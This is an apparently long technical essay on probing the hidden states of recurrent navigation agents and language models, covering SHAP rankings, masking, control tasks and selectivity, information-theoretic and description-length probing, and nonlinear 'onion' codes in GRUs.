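Friedman notes that boosted trees give the same result under any strictly increasing transformation of an input, such as taking its logarithm. Only the order of the values matters. If a unit moves between 0.9990 and 0.9994, a tree can split it at 0.9992 as easily as it can split a unit that ranges from −1 to 1. SHAP will give both units the same credit if their values come in the same order.

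The agent's own layers, by contrast, are sensitive to the size of a change. A linear policy head multiplies each unit by a weight, so a change of 0.0004 in a unit would need a weight of 2,500 to move an action's score by one. The GRU's next update also starts from weighted sums of the old hidden state. A tree can therefore decode information that is in practice too faint for the rest of the network to use.

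Such units could arise as a by-product of the GRU's update rule. Suppose a unit starts at 0, its candidate value is always 1, and its update gate is always 0.1. After $t$ steps its value is $1 - 0.9^t$, which is 0.995 after 50 steps and 0.99997 after 100. The unit looks constant for most of the episode, but its exact value gives the number of steps taken, until rounding hides the difference. Agents tend to be further from the start later in an episode, so a tree could use this unit to predict distance from the start even if the unit's value didn't depend on distance. This is a guess about iSEE, but plotting the top-ranked units against elapsed time would be an easy way to check.

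### What happened when the researchers masked units

Dwivedi and colleagues then masked the units that ranked highest for a concept and had the agent navigate without them. Masking 10 of the top units for target visibility hurt performance far more than masking 50 random units.

This is the study's best evidence that SHAP found something the agent depends on. The ten units SHAP picked are 2% of the memory and the 50 random units are about 10%, so a general loss of capacity can't explain the result. The evidence is stronger because the random set had five times as many chances to include something important.

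A better control than random units would be ten units that match the top-ranked ones in activity and outgoing weights but have low SHAP values for target visibility. The top-ranked units might be unusually active or have large weights in the policy head, in which case masking them would do a lot of damage whatever they encode. The kind of failure also matters. If the agent uses these units to register that the target is in view, masking them should make it walk past the target more often, but it should still move around furniture almost as well as before.

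Ranking units for a single concept can be misleading. Masking the top units for distance from the start also hurt the agent, but six of those units were also among the top units for target visibility, and these six explained the damage. A researcher who had probed only for distance would probably have wrongly concluded that the agent keeps track of its distance from the start and needs that information.

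Masking is also hard to interpret when a unit is nearly constant. A probe might use fluctuations of 0.0004 in a unit whose value stays near 0.999, but setting that unit to 0 changes it by about 2,500 times as much. The policy head was trained with a steady contribution from the unit, so the agent may fail because that contribution is gone, even if it never used the fluctuations. Setting the unit to its average value instead would remove the information and keep the constant part.

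### A ranking for the probe or for the agent?

SHAP explains the probe's predictions, and its calculation doesn't use the agent's policy. If one replaced the policy head with random weights after recording the hidden states, every SHAP value would stay the same. A high-ranked unit is one that this probe relied on, given the labels and trajectories it was trained with. In iSEE, only the masking experiment tests whether the agent relies on that unit.

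Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, measured how much the two can differ. They ranked the units of language models, mainly a multilingual version of BERT with 768 units per layer, by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. One ranking came from the weights of a linear probe, and another from a probe that assumes each unit's values follow a bell curve. The third used no probe and compared each unit's average value across classes, such as masculine and feminine words.

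They first checked the rankings in the usual way, by training probes on only the top units. The choice of probe often mattered more than the ranking. One probe trained on units from a random or even reversed ranking could beat another trained on its own top-ranked units. A high score on the top units is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is good.

Next they shifted the top units towards the values typical of another class and checked whether the model's output changed the grammatical attribute but kept the word, as when "makes" becomes "made". For Spanish gender in an early layer, this happened for 37% of words when they shifted 50 units from the probe-free ranking, 29% with 50 units from the linear probe's ranking, and 25% with 80 units from the bell-curve probe's ranking. The probe-free ranking usually did best in these tests, although it was usually behind the other two when the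 goal was to train an accurate probe.

The size of the gap may not carry over, because boosted trees are a different kind of probe and an agent isn't a language model. There is some reason to expect a larger gap with trees, though, because they can use combinations of units and tiny fluctuations that a difference in averages would miss. It would be easy to repeat the iSEE masking experiment with units chosen by the difference between their averages when the target is and isn't visible. If masking those units did more damage than masking the SHAP units, using the trees would have made the ranking worse.

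### Deep trees on 59 trajectories

There is a good case for probing a hidden state with gradient-boosted trees, because they find interactions that a linear probe can't and don't need the units rescaled. According to Friedman, they are also quite robust to irrelevant inputs, which helps when most of the 512 units are unrelated to the concept. Tree SHAP makes the resulting model relatively easy to examine.

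The case for trees of depth 10 is weaker. Such a tree can have 1,024 leaves, with an average of about 27 of the 28,000 training time steps in each. But neighbouring time steps are so alike that 27 of them may amount to little more than one observation. Six levels of splits can separate 64 groups, which is more than the number of training trajectories. If the hidden state differs enough between trajectories, a tree could use six levels to identify the trajectory and the other four to divide it into 16 stretches of about 30 steps. It could then store the right answer for each stretch without learning anything general about the concept.

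The validation data came from other trajectories, so this kind of memorising shouldn't inflate the reported scores and would more likely lower them. It can affect the ranking more, because SHAP explains whatever the probe does and so can also credit units that helped the trees recognise particular training trajectories. XGBoost's penalties limit this problem but don't remove it. For example, under squared error with $\lambda = 1$, a leaf of 27 time steps keeps 27/28 of its unpenalised value, even if all 27 come from a single moment when the agent stood facing a wall.

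Similarity between time steps also makes the scores less certain than 20,000 validation samples would suggest. A standard formula for grouped data estimates the effective number of independent samples as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of time steps per trajectory and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two time steps of the same trajectory. With $n$ = 20,000, $m$ = 476 and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the 20,000 time steps are worth about 410. For a concept that rarely changes within a trajectory, the number would be closer to 42.

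With so few trajectories, it makes sense to use cross-validation to test on all of them, as Jaderberg and colleagues did with their games. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models, with five groups of questions, because the hidden states within one chain of reasoning are also strongly correlated. With the same design, Dwivedi and colleagues could test on 101 trajectories instead of 42, and the spread between groups would give a rough idea of the uncertainty.

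Shallower trees would also be worth trying. In one of Friedman's examples, with 13,317 mineral samples and 11 inputs, trees with six leaves predicted as well as trees with 21. Friedman also warns that large trees are unstable, meaning a small change in the data can produce quite different splits, and gives the use of small trees as one reason boosting is more stable. A hidden state may not need a nonlinear probe at all. When Allchin replaced linear probes with small neural networks, the networks still failed in 103 of the 106 cases where the linear probes had failed to find the task's state.

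The most direct check on the unit ranking is to train the probe several times on different subsets of the trajectories and compare the top ten units. If the same units rank highly each time, the ranking at least reflects something stable in the hidden state. If they change from run to run, either the trees are overfitting to particular trajectories, or many units carry the same information and the trees split on some of them more or less arbitrarily. If the information is duplicated in this way, masking ten units might do little harm even if the agent uses the concept constantly, because other units still carry it.

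## Does the accuracy belong to the network or to the probe?

The depth-10 trees that Dwivedi and colleagues used have enough leaves to store a separate answer for every cell of a fairly large map. Such a probe could score well on "the mug is visible" even if the hidden state encoded only the agent's location, because the probe could learn which locations have a view of the mug.

If the hidden state preserves the agent's inputs, any function of those inputs is also a function of the hidden state, so a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn it. Similarly, a large image classifier trained on raw camera images could recognise mugs, but that wouldn't show that the camera has a concept of mugs. A probe's capacity is how complicated a mapping it can learn by itself. The higher the capacity, the less a good score shows about what the agent has learned.

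### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model, not an agent, whose LSTM layers read a sentence in both directions. The probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had.

Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. If "dog" drew "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test sentences got the label "adverb". ELMo's training could not have organised its activations around these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

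| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are practically tied on the real tags. On the random tags, even the linear probe memorises a lot, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units does far better. This is expected, since it has about 1.07 million weights and the linear probe has about 46,000.

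A selectivity of 4.5 shows that the large probe could have reached 97.3% by memorising, but we can't tell from that accuracy whether it did. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units is more informative. The probe lost 12 points on the random tags and almost nothing on the real ones, so it didn't need most of its capacity for the real task.

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably make the nonlinear probes more selective. Training on fewer sentences did make them more selective when the task was predicting parts of speech. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, restraining the probe lowered accuracy. The simplest probe scored 89.0% and a one-hidden-layer network scored 92.3%, but the network's selectivity was slightly negative (−0.7).

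### A control task for an agent

A navigation agent doesn't read words, but it does return to the same places. For an agent that moves around one fixed map, a control task could work like this:

1. Divide the map into cells and draw a random label for each cell, with the same proportions of "yes" and "no" as the real concept.
2. Give every time step the label of the cell the agent is in, using the same labels in training and test episodes.
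3. Train the same kind of probe with the same settings on the same hidden states.
4. Test it on held-out episodes, subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real concept, and repeat with several sets of random labels.

The test episodes have to revisit cells from the training episodes for memorisation to help. Suppose 80% of the test steps fall in those cells, and the two labels are equally common. A probe that had memorised every cell's label would then score 90%, from the 80% it had memorised and, by chance, half of the remaining 20%. If the test maps are new to the probe, as they were for Wijmans and colleagues' collision probe, it can't have memorised the test locations, which is a stronger safeguard than a good selectivity score.

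If visibility depends on which way the agent faces, the control task should assign a random label to each combination of cell and heading, rather than to each cell. For a quantity such as distance, it can assign each cell a random number. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses control tasks for regression probes as well as classifiers.

A probe's accuracy could also come from tracking time, which a language-model study controlled for in a similar setting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses linear probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would help the model answer correctly if copied into a run without the reasoning. Earlier positions in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well by decoding position alone. To control for this, the study trained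 probes on labels that gave each position one fixed random value. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUC of 0.836 and the control probes 0.615, a difference (selectivity) of 0.221. The equivalent control for an agent would give each time step in the episode one fixed random label.

### Linear probe against boosted trees in a corridor

Suppose an agent walks up and down a corridor of eight cells, spending equal time in each, and one hidden unit stores the agent's position. The mug is visible from cells 5 to 8. The last row of the table uses a single set of random labels.

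| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug visible | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Random label | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

A linear probe on one unit is a single cut-off. For the mug, it puts the cut-off between cells 4 and 5 and classifies every cell correctly. For the random labels, its best option is the same cut-off with its predictions reversed, which gets cells 2 and 7 wrong. Its control accuracy is 75% and its selectivity is 25 points.

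The random labels change five times along the corridor, so boosted trees with one split each need at least five different cut-offs to fit them. A hundred or so trees are enough to do this, and they score 100% on both tasks, so their selectivity is zero. There are 256 ways to label eight cells "yes" or "no". The trees can fit all of them, while a single cut-off can fit only 16. So once the hidden state contained the agent's position, the trees were guaranteed a perfect score on the mug, but the linear probe was not.

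Even the linear result doesn't show that the agent registers the mug, since this hidden unit holds only position. Selectivity measures how easily the probe could have memorised its answers, not whether the concept is correlated with something else that the agent stores.

The capacity of boosted trees depends on several settings:

- **Depth.** A tree of depth $d$ can divide the hidden states into up to $2^d$ groups. One tree of depth 3 can fit any labelling of the corridor, and one tree of depth 1 does no better than the linear probe.
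- **Number of trees and learning rate.** Each extra tree can add new cut-offs, and the learning rate $\nu$ sets how much of each tree the model keeps. Under squared error, if every tree gives a certain cell its own leaf, the fraction of that cell's error left after $M$ trees is $(1-\nu)^M$. With $\nu = 0.1$, that is 35% after 10 trees and practically nothing after 100, so a low learning rate restrains the probe only if the number of trees is also limited.
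- **Leaf size and penalties.** A minimum number of time steps per leaf stops the trees from isolating rarely visited cells, and XGBoost's $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ have a similar effect.
- **Sample size.** To memorise, a probe has to have seen every cell, but a few cells on either side of the boundary are enough to learn a single cut-off. Using fewer training episodes therefore hurts memorisation first, unless the real concept is itself complicated.

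A sensible way to choose the probe's size is to vary the depth and number of trees, measure accuracy on the real concept and on the random labels using separate validation episodes, and pick the smallest model whose accuracy on the concept is still close to the best. If accuracy on the concept falls as quickly as accuracy on the random labels when the model shrinks, the trees were probably memorising, or else the hidden state encodes the concept in a complicated way.

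### Why shuffled labels are a different test

In a similar-sounding check, many researchers shuffle the real labels across all time steps and retrain the probe. In the corridor, cell 3 could then be labeled "yes" on one visit and "no" on the next. The label of a held-out time step would be unrelated to its cell or anything else in the hidden state, so no probe could do better than guessing the more common answer.

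The linear probe and the trees would both score about 50%, because held-out accuracy on shuffled labels is close to the majority-class score whatever the probe's capacity. Subtracting that score from their accuracy on the mug would make them look equally trustworthy, even though the trees can memorise any labelling of the corridor. Accuracy on the *training* steps would be more informative, because only a high-capacity probe can fit that much noise, but researchers usually report the held-out figure.

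Shuffling the labels tests whether the score could have come from chance or from a mistake in the procedure, such as picking the best of many layers on the test set. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it roughly this way, as a check on the association between labels and hidden states. But shuffling can miss another common mistake, a random split that puts near-identical neighbouring steps in both the training and test sets. Shuffling gives those steps unrelated labels, so the leak that inflated the real score does not inflate the control score.

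The two tests are easy to confuse. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of vision-language models, calls randomly shuffled labels a "control task" and takes low accuracy on them as support for its probes. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer, which looks more like Hewitt and Liang's design. But a control task needs recurring inputs as well as random labels. If each question occurs only once, no test question appears in training, so memorising answers can't help and the fixed labels work like shuffled ones.

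### The case for using the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, think it is a mistake to prefer weak probes. They argue that the natural reading of "how much does the hidden state encode about the concept?" is the mutual information between the two,

$$I(C; h) = H(C) - H(C \mid h),$$

where $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about the concept in bits and $H(C \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the hidden state. Nobody can compute $H(C \mid h)$ directly. But if a probe gives probability $q(C \mid h)$ to the correct label, its average loss is

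$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(C \mid h)] = H(C \mid h) + \text{(a penalty for imperfect predictions)},$$

and the penalty is never negative. So $H(C)$ minus the probe's loss on new data can only underestimate the mutual information, apart from sampling error. Suppose the mug is visible half the time, which makes $H(C)$ one bit. A linear probe with a loss of 0.6 bits shows that the hidden state has at least 0.4 bits about the mug. Trees with a loss of 0.3 bits show that it has at least 0.7. Both statements are true, and the second is more informative, so one should use the best probe available.

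On this view, the representation can encode the concept and the probe can also have learned the task, because a probe can't predict new labels from a hidden state that has no information about them. Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising memorisation, since memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising.

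In the corridor, the hidden unit gives the agent's cell, and the cell determines the random label, so the hidden state carries one full bit of information about the random labels, as much as it carries about the mug. Pimentel and colleagues are right that the trees don't create information. But mutual information can't distinguish a concept the agent has organised its memory around from an arbitrary labelling someone invented afterwards, and a researcher who wants to know what the agent has learned needs to make that distinction.

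### A hidden state knows no more than its history

Mutual information also has an upper limit. The data processing inequality states that processing data can't add information about anything outside the data. A recurrent agent computes its hidden state from what it has observed and done, so

$$I(C_t; h_t) \le I(C_t;\, o_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where the $o$'s are observations and the $a$'s are actions. The hidden state may hold more about the concept than the current observation does, but it can never hold more than the whole history.

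If the hidden state preserves the history perfectly, the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for BERT, a language model that reads whole sentences. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, BERT's output contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of language, not of BERT. They accept this conclusion and say it casts doubt on the whole practice of probing for information.

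The argument is weaker for agents, because their memories are small. Pimentel and colleagues set aside the limited precision of computer numbers, but a GRU with 512 units stored as 32-bit numbers can hold at most 16,384 bits. A single uncompressed frame from the Capture the Flag agent's camera is 169,344 bits at 8 bits per colour. Game frames would compress well because they are highly repetitive, but after hundreds of steps an agent will usually have lost something, so it makes sense to ask how much it has kept about a concept.

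Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks as probes for each estimate and kept the best. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. For parts of speech, BERT gave higher estimates in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, its estimate was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. The true value can't be lower, since BERT's vectors identify the word and so contain all the information in its fastText vector. The estimate was lower because the probes were imperfect and had limited data. So even the best-probe approach partly measured how easy the information was to learn, and Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should try to define ease of extraction.

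*Before the Choice* (2026) takes a similar position on language models. The input already fixes everything a deterministic network computes, so the question is how the network organises the information and whether the network uses it.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that takes the reader's abilities into account. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its contents as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else it is useless. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the loss of the best member of the family:

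$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[h](C)\bigr].$$

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing the hidden state,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid h),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C)$ is the loss of the best predictor that ignores $h$. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains linear regressions with a fixed level of Gaussian noise, usable information is R² times the variance of the concept, up to a constant factor. A researcher who reports the R² of a linear distance probe is already estimating it.

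In the corridor, linear probes can extract one bit of information about the mug but only roughly 0.08 bits about the random labels. Boosted trees can extract one bit about each.

Computation can increase usable information. Decrypting a message creates usable information for an ordinary reader, and a network layer can do the same for a linear probe. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, a computed feature adds no new information but makes existing information easier to use. So "training made the mug's visibility linearly usable" is a meaningful claim about an agent, even if the camera images already contained everything needed to tell whether the mug was visible.

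The answer now depends on the probe family $\mathcal{V}$, which has to be chosen to fit the question. Linear probes are the right family for finding out what a linear policy head could read from the hidden state at this step. Boosted trees don't correspond to any part of the agent.

Another variant suits the study of memory. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a representation adds to a baseline. With the current observation as the baseline, the quantity is

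$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h_t \to C_t \mid o_t) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C_t \mid o_t) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C_t \mid o_t, h_t).$$

In practice, one trains a probe on the observation with zeros in place of the hidden state, trains another on both together, and compares their losses. This can reveal more than training a separate probe on each and subtracting the scores. Suppose the observation and the hidden state each provide 0.5 bits about the mug, and together they provide 0.9. Subtracting the separate scores gives zero, but the hidden state adds 0.4 bits to what the observation provides.

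### Charging the probe for what it has to learn

Usable information depends on the best predictor in the family and does not account for how hard that predictor is to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes that difficulty in the score. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels, and lower is better.

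Their online code works in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the second block, paying few bits for labels the probe expected and many for surprises. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode the third block, and continue to the end. If $B_j$ is the set of time steps in block $j$, and $q_j$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before it, the total for $S$ blocks is

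$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \, \sum_{t \in B_j} \bigl[-\log_2 q_j(C_t \mid h_t)\bigr],$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block.

Here is an invented example with 800 yes-or-no labels from two agents.

| Block | Labels | Agent A, bits per label | Agent B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
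| Total bits | | 290 | 415 |

By the last block the probes are equally good, so an ordinary test score would be the same for both agents. The code is shorter for agent A because its probe needed fewer examples to learn the concept from the hidden state. With real agents, each block should consist of whole episodes, for the same reason that a test set should.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a network probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

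| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, no context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

On the first LSTM layer, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. On the word vectors, accuracy is higher for the random tags, because a word's real tag can depend on context, unlike its random tag. The code was still shorter for the real tags at all ten probe sizes that Voita and Titov tried, although accuracy was higher for the random tags at eight of them.

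They also used a second kind of code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself and removes unnecessary units during training. On the first LSTM layer, this left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Training therefore determined the probe's size, which Hewitt and Liang had to search for by hand.

Description length addresses the capacity problem well because it allows a flexible probe but penalizes the flexibility. The score still needs a comparison, since 96 kilobits means little without the 515. It also depends on the family of probes and how they learn. For example, boosted trees will have a longer code than a linear probe for a concept with a diagonal boundary, even if the agent's own layers could easily read that concept.

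### When control tasks rank probes differently

Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared three ways of reading parts of speech from the language model GPT-2. Two were ordinary probes, one linear and one a small neural network. The third kept GPT-2's weights fixed and tuned vectors placed before the input so that GPT-2 itself would output the part of speech.

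| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, randomised GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
| Neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods. But when Li and colleagues replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, prompting did hardly better than always giving the most common tag (12.6%), while the other two methods still learned a good deal. By that test, prompting itself contributes least to the accuracy.

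Li and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on random labels can come only from the probe. On the randomised GPT-2, all three methods did much worse on the random tags too, and prompting fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. Memorising a tag for each word requires recognising the word, and trained activations make that easier. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the network as well as the probe.

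With the same kind of linear probe, Hewitt and Liang found a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first LSTM layer and 31.4 on the second, although accuracy was slightly lower on the second. They suggest this is because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

However, the control task's ranking may not be wrong. Prompting works through all of GPT-2's layers, so it can use the trained network's ability to memorise, and the results with random tags show that it does. A network with random weights doesn't have that ability. The two tests therefore measure different things, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls.

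A probe on an agent's hidden states may score low on random cell labels because it has too little capacity to memorise them or because the hidden state does not identify the cell. Training the same probe to predict the cell itself would help to tell these explanations apart. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing ordinary probes on the same hidden states, and riskier for comparing two agents, because one may keep better track of where it is.

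### What researchers now report

The theoretical dispute was never settled, but researchers have converged on a few practices. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus as the view that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control. Its own control combines random labels with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the inputs. The survey by Barez and colleagues recommends reporting control-task baselines, using probes that are no more expressive than necessary, and checking that results hold across random seeds and data splits. These recommendations are closer to Hewitt and Liang's position than to that of Pimentel and colleagues.

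*Why2Speak* (2026), a typical recent example, probes a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation. It uses logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, compares this probe with classifiers that see only the input text, and averages shuffled-label controls over five seeds. It chooses which layer to report using only the training data. The design is careful, but the shuffled-label controls don't measure memorisation, which matters much more for deep boosted trees than for a penalised linear probe.

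Control tasks are also worth averaging over seeds. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) runs two kinds of random control and finds that they differ more in their spread than in their averages, so it compares each result with the spread of its control. In the corridor, 2 of the 70 ways to label half the cells "yes" can be fitted with a single cut-off. A researcher whose only control task used one of these labelings would measure zero selectivity for the linear probe.

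## What follows when a flexible probe succeeds and a linear one fails?

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor with a door in the middle. Hidden unit 1 is +1 when the agent is east of the door and −1 when it is west. Unit 2 is +1 when the agent faces west and −1 when it faces east. The door is ahead exactly when the two units have the same sign.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Product | Door ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
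| +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | yes |

If the four cases are equally common, logistic regression scores at chance. Each unit is positive in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so putting weight on either unit doesn't reduce the loss, and the probe predicts a probability of 0.5 for every case. A straight line could classify three of the four cases correctly by separating one case from the other three, but its logistic loss would be higher than that of the constant 0.5.

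As in the earlier same-sign example, a decision tree of depth 2 scores 100%, but in a larger network it needs some luck to find the right splits. The first split doesn't help until the second is made, so a tree that picks the best split at each stage could easily start with an unrelated unit if there are 512 to choose from.

The 50-point gap would appear whether or not the agent stores "door ahead" in a nonlinear code. This hidden state holds only which side the agent is on and which way it faces. The agent may never combine the two, in which case only the tree computes whether the door is ahead. Another agent could have exactly the same activations but also a later step that compares the signs and acts on the result, and that agent does have a nonlinear code for the door. Each probe would get the same score on both agents.

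The weak form of the *linear representation hypothesis* is that networks encode some concepts as directions in activation space. The strong form is that they encode all concepts this way. If the strong form were true, every gap between a flexible probe's success and a linear probe's failure would be due to the probes rather than to a nonlinear encoding in the network.

### GRUs that store position as magnitude

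Csordás, Manning and colleagues reported a counterexample to the strong form in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained GRUs, which were not agents, to repeat a sequence of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The GRU reads the sequence, gets a start signal and outputs the tokens in order, with its previous output as the input at each step. Its hidden state after reading therefore has to contain the whole sequence. Networks with 48 and 64 units reproduced 95% and 97% of the test sequences exactly, and larger ones reproduced practically all of them.

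The researchers then froze the GRUs and trained probes to predict the whole sequence from that hidden state. They also tried three ways of changing a token in the memory and checked whether the GRU then output the changed sequence.

| Units | Linear probe | Small neural network probe | Swap single tokens | Swap token pairs | "Onion" edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
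| 64 | 1% | 4% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 97% | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The swaps test for linear codes by searching for a set of directions that holds the token at one position, or a pair of neighbouring tokens, and replacing its contents with those from another sequence. In networks with 512 or more units, each position has its own directions, while in networks with 256 units the directions hold pairs. Neither swap works in the two smallest networks, although these networks can clearly remember the sequence.

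Csordás and colleagues explain the small networks with what they call an onion representation, in which a token has the same direction at every position in the sequence, and its position sets the magnitude. In a version with one unit and two possible tokens, + and −, the first token adds 1 or −1 to the unit, and the second adds 0.4 or −0.4.

| Sequence | Value of the unit | After removing the first token |
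|---|---|---|
| + + | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| + − | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| − + | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| − − | −1.4 | −0.4 |

The sign of the unit's value gives the first token. The second token alternates as the value rises (−, +, −, +), so no single cut-off can read it. Once the first token is subtracted, the sign of what remains gives the second. The GRU decodes its memory in the same way. Its linear output layer reads the token with the largest magnitude, which is fed back as the next input. The update then subtracts that token, so the next largest can be read. With longer sequences the magnitudes continue as 0.16, 0.064 and so on, and the combined magnitude of the later tokens is always smaller than that of the current one.

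Good evidence supports this account. In the 64-unit network, the update gates close gradually and together as the sequence comes in, which would store each token at a smaller scale than the last. In the 1,024-unit network, they close sharply and at different times. The onion edit adds the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, scaled by position, and it succeeds 87% of the time with 64 units. Holding constant the parameters that determine how the scale changes with position reduced success to 21%. A probe designed to remove one token at a time recovered 97% of the sequences.

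The most convincing result comes from a control in which the GRU did not receive its own outputs, so it could not peel its memory in this way. The linear probe on the 64-unit GRU then scored 89% instead of 1%. So 64 units are enough for a mostly linear code, and the small networks learned the onion code only when they could read it.

The onion edit also works on the large networks, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The case for an onion code in the small networks also depends on the linear swaps failing. The linear probe's 1% accuracy overstates its failure, because a sequence counts as correct only if every token is right. A probe that got each of nine tokens right 60% of the time would reproduce the whole sequence in about 1% of cases.

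The small neural network also did strikingly badly. For the clearest nonlinear code in these experiments, the gap between the linear probe and the flexible one is 3 points. The gap is largest at 128 units, where the code seems to be partly linear. Csordás and colleagues did not try boosted trees. These could read the second token in the table with three cut-offs, but a code that ran diagonally across many units would be harder for them to read.

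An onion code suits a task in which the network needs its memories in a fixed order. It would be much less useful to an agent that might need any remembered fact at any moment, and Csordás and colleagues say it is unclear whether such codes help in more realistic tasks. They have shown that a recurrent network can learn a nonlinear code and use it.

### What can the agent itself read?

The small GRUs take several steps to decode a nonlinear code through a linear output layer. The number of steps also matters for the agent in the corridor. Suppose its policy head is linear, and it should open the door if the door is ahead and turn round otherwise. The difference between the two actions' scores is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so the head, like a linear probe, cannot make this choice correctly in all four cases in one step.

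One update later, it can. A GRU computes its candidate values by passing weighted sums through the function tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose two of the candidate units compute

$$c_1 = \tanh(h_1 + h_2 - 1), \qquad c_2 = \tanh(h_1 + h_2 + 1).$$

$c_1 - c_2$ is −0.23 if $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the same sign and −1.52 if they have opposite signs. As long as the update gate passes these values into the new hidden state, a weighted sum can now separate the two cases, and the agent can open the door one step late.

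To test whether the agent combines the ingredients, we can label each time step $t$ by whether the door was ahead, then train linear probes to predict that label from the hidden states at $t$, $t+1$ and $t+2$. If the score jumps from chance to nearly perfect at $t+1$, the recurrence has probably combined them. If it stays at chance through $t+2$, the agent probably hasn't combined them, or at least not in a form that a linear policy head could use by then. The new camera image at $t+1$ may also show the door, so the test needs an observation baseline for that step.

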